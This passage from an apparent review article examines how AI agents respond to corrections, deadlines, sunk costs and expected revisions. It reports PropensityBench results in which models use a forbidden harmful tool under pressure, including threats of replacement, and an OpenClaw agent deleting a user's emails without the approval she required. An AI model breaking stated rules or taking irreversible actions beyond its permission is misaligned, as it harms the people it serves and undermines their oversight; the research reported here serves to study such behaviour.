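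Doubting the correction was also partly reasonable, because it appeared in the middle of the model's own reasoning, where users do not normally write, although the instructions said to expect updates there. When Wu and colleagues put the correction in a separate user message instead, accuracy was higher than when they inserted it into the reasoning without explanation. As with the stop orders that models could not verify, part of the problem is that the model cannot identify who wrote a message.

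The main results come from small models that anyone can download, because companies do not usually let outsiders edit the working of their best models. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the smallest was much worse at using corrections than the other two, so even larger models may do better.

### Less time to think

Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when time runs short. In the harshest version, they cut off the model's reasoning and made it answer. Accuracy was generally lower the earlier they did this. On harder problems, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. Cutting the model off would then have saved a user much less time than they expected.

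In a less strict version, the model was asked to answer faster but could keep thinking. This did little harm on easy problems. On harder ones, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 sometimes stopped thinking almost at once and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent, and panic accounted for most of the loss. When the request came near the end of the work, some models spent longer discussing it than they would have needed to finish.

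Instructions to be brief made panic more likely. On one set of competition problems, the ordinary version of Qwen3 panicked in 3.8 per cent of cases, while a version told to keep its working short panicked in 13.1 per cent.

The model rushed because the user told it to be quick, which doesn't show that it would rush to finish before the user changes their mind. The result does complicate tests for that behavior, because a model could also read a warning that the owner may soon interrupt as a hint to be quick. The control runs described earlier would help distinguish a model that is following such a hint from one that is trying to finish before it can be interrupted.

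### Deadlines and forbidden shortcuts

An agent under pressure may also break a rule to get its work done. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models in 979 simulated workplace scenarios involving computer security, dangerous biology and chemistry, and AI systems that spread themselves. In each scenario, the agent had a safe tool and a forbidden one, both presented as ways to complete the task. Its instructions described the harm that the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so the agent could obey the rule or finish the task, but not both.

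If the agent did not use the forbidden tool in the first round, it received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages and had another round of attempts after each one. The researchers ran every scenario with six kinds of pressure, including shortage of time, financial loss and threats to the agent itself. In the messages about time, the deadline went from more than six months away to less than an hour away, and the consequences of missing it went from mild to disastrous.

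| Scenarios in which the model used the forbidden tool (%) | Before any pressure | By the end, all six kinds | By the end, time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6 | 46.9 | 46.4 |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" in more than 99 per cent of cases, so ignorance of the rule does not explain these figures.

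The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 per cent overstates the effect of pressure, however, because the later figure also gives the models up to twelve more rounds in which to fail. If GPT-4o had the same 4.7 per cent chance of using the forbidden tool in each of 13 rounds, with no pressure at all, it would use it in

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³,

or about 46 per cent of scenarios. That is almost exactly what the researchers found with pressure. The same calculation gives 38 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, far more than its actual 12.2, and 39 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half its actual 77.8. The calculation exaggerates what repetition alone would do, since a model that resists once in a scenario will probably resist again. But it shows why the study needed a control with extra rounds and no urgent messages.

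Pressure affects some models much more than others. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in about 4 per cent of scenarios in the first round, and in a further 27 per cent in the round after the first urgent message. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were about 4 and 10 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4 they were about 4 per cent in both rounds, so the first message seems to have made little difference to it. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

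Agents also used the forbidden tool more often when the researchers gave it a harmless-sounding name and left its description and the warnings unchanged. Average use rose from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent, and o4-mini's use rose from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. An archive agent might be readier to use a function called "free up space" than one called "destroy originals", even if it had read what both do.

#### Why a deadline differs from a revision

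An agent that works faster to meet a deadline is at least trying to give its principal what she asked for, since a deadline comes from someone who wants the job done. An agent that hurries to finish before its principal changes her mind is trying to complete something she may soon not want at all. The two also need different remedies, because extending the deadline lets the first agent slow down but gives the second agent's principal more time to change her mind.

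The test by Sehwag and colleagues shows how readily a model breaks a rule when the alternative is failure. It does not measure speed, because the agents could not complete the task sooner by the safe route. Time pressure did not stand out among the six kinds of pressure, whose averages ranged only from 42.8 to 49.0 per cent.

The threats to the agent are closer to an expected revision. These messages said that its managers might restrict or replace it, and the average was 45.3 per cent. But they also pressed the agent to complete the task, so it may have used the forbidden tool to satisfy its managers and avoid being replaced, rather than to finish before being replaced. A version in which the managers had already decided, and finishing the task could not change their minds, would separate these motives.

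### Money already spent

An agent may also stick to an old plan because of the effort or money it has already invested. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for this with an investment exercise that the psychologist Barry Staw devised in the 1970s. The model plays an executive who gives $10 million to one of a company's two divisions. It then learns how that division has done over five years and divides another $20 million between the two. In other runs, a predecessor made the first decision. Staw found that people gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

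The model did the reverse, giving a failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen that division itself and $5.18 million if its predecessor had. A successful division got about $14 million in either case. With 500 runs of each kind, the human pattern was fairly clearly absent, at least for one model and one exercise.

In a second experiment, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. It never supported a plan to put more money into a failing division. But it also rejected 94 per cent of plans to put more into one that was doing well, so it may have been wary of concentrating money in one place, regardless of earlier results.

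The results were very different when the wording gave the model a personal stake. Barkett and colleagues told the model that it had championed one division for over twenty years, that its reputation and stock options depended on that division, and that it was going through a divorce and had a child's university fees to pay. The model then gave the failing division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget. The stock options weaken this as evidence of a sunk-cost effect, because they would give a person a selfish reason to support the division even if nobody had spent anything on it yet. The experiment had no version that removed the options and kept the long history.

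Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of the model discuss the decision. When one copy decided and the other only advised, the pair favoured the failing division in 46 per cent of runs. When they decided as equals, they favoured it in 99 per cent. If this is right, adding a second model as a check could make this bias worse.

There are reasons to doubt it, though. The reported average shares for one division cannot all be correct, because they were 46 and 99 per cent for two groups of almost the same size, but 49 per cent for both groups together. The discussion of the results also lists this experiment among those in which the model behaved rationally.

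Other work suggests a bias towards continuing. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models recommend continuing a failing project when the prompt mentions sunk costs, even if the expected value favours stopping. A test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) could help explain why. It gives a model a past decision and evidence that the decision was wrong, then asks how likely the model is to change it. Some versions attribute the decision to the model and others to somebody else. A model that is merely cautious about changing course should answer the same way in both.

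The evidence therefore does not support a general claim about whether language models honour sunk costs. The same model can abandon a failing investment under one prompt and put more money into it under another, so a principal who wants to know how a reviewing model will behave has to test it with the role and instructions it will have in use.

### An instruction to wait that disappeared

A requirement for approval can fail outside a laboratory, as it did when an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director. The agent had reliably suggested deletions and waited for Yue's answer on a small practice inbox. But her real inbox was much larger, and the software lost her instruction to wait when it shortened the conversation.

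Willison reproduces one of the agent's commands, which included a note describing a "nuclear option" of deleting everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was using. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she called her reliance on the earlier test a "rookie mistake".

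Another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to act unprompted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply that she had deleted all such instructions she could find beforehand, but might have missed something. Accounts of the damage differ. A speaker at a technology conference said that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete her emails.

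Yue's explanation is that the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval. If so, it was not hurrying to act before she could decide, although she joked that it was "speedrunning" the deletion. Her rule existed only in a conversation that the software could shorten. An email account that required her confirmation for every deletion would have enforced the rule even after the agent lost it.

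### Which results bear on lock-in

The web and reasoning tests show how well models adapt to a change. Most of the failures the researchers could explain came from doubt or from settings left over from the old task. The web agents had no warning that a change was coming. The reasoning models did, but nothing they wrote could have made it harder for the user to correct them. PropensityBench shows that some models will take a harmful shortcut rather than fail, and the panic results show that a request for speed can produce careless work. None of these tests gave an agent the chance to limit its principal's ability to change course.

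The sunk-cost experiments are relevant to lock-in, but they test the party that gets locked in, such as a model that reviews another's work. An agent that reported to o4-mini in its plain executive role would gain little by spending money that brought the showroom no closer to completion. It might gain more if its reviewer were told to play a manager with a career invested in the project.

A direct test of lock-in could ask an agent to book a traveller's hotel, with a refundable room and a non-refundable one available at the same price. The experimenters would vary the stated chance that the traveller will change her plans. An agent that serves her should choose the refundable room whenever a change is possible. An agent that wants the trip to go ahead as planned has a reason to choose the non-refundable room, and that reason gets stronger as the chance that she will cancel rises. An agent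 that picks at random, or always takes the first room listed, will do so regardless of that chance.
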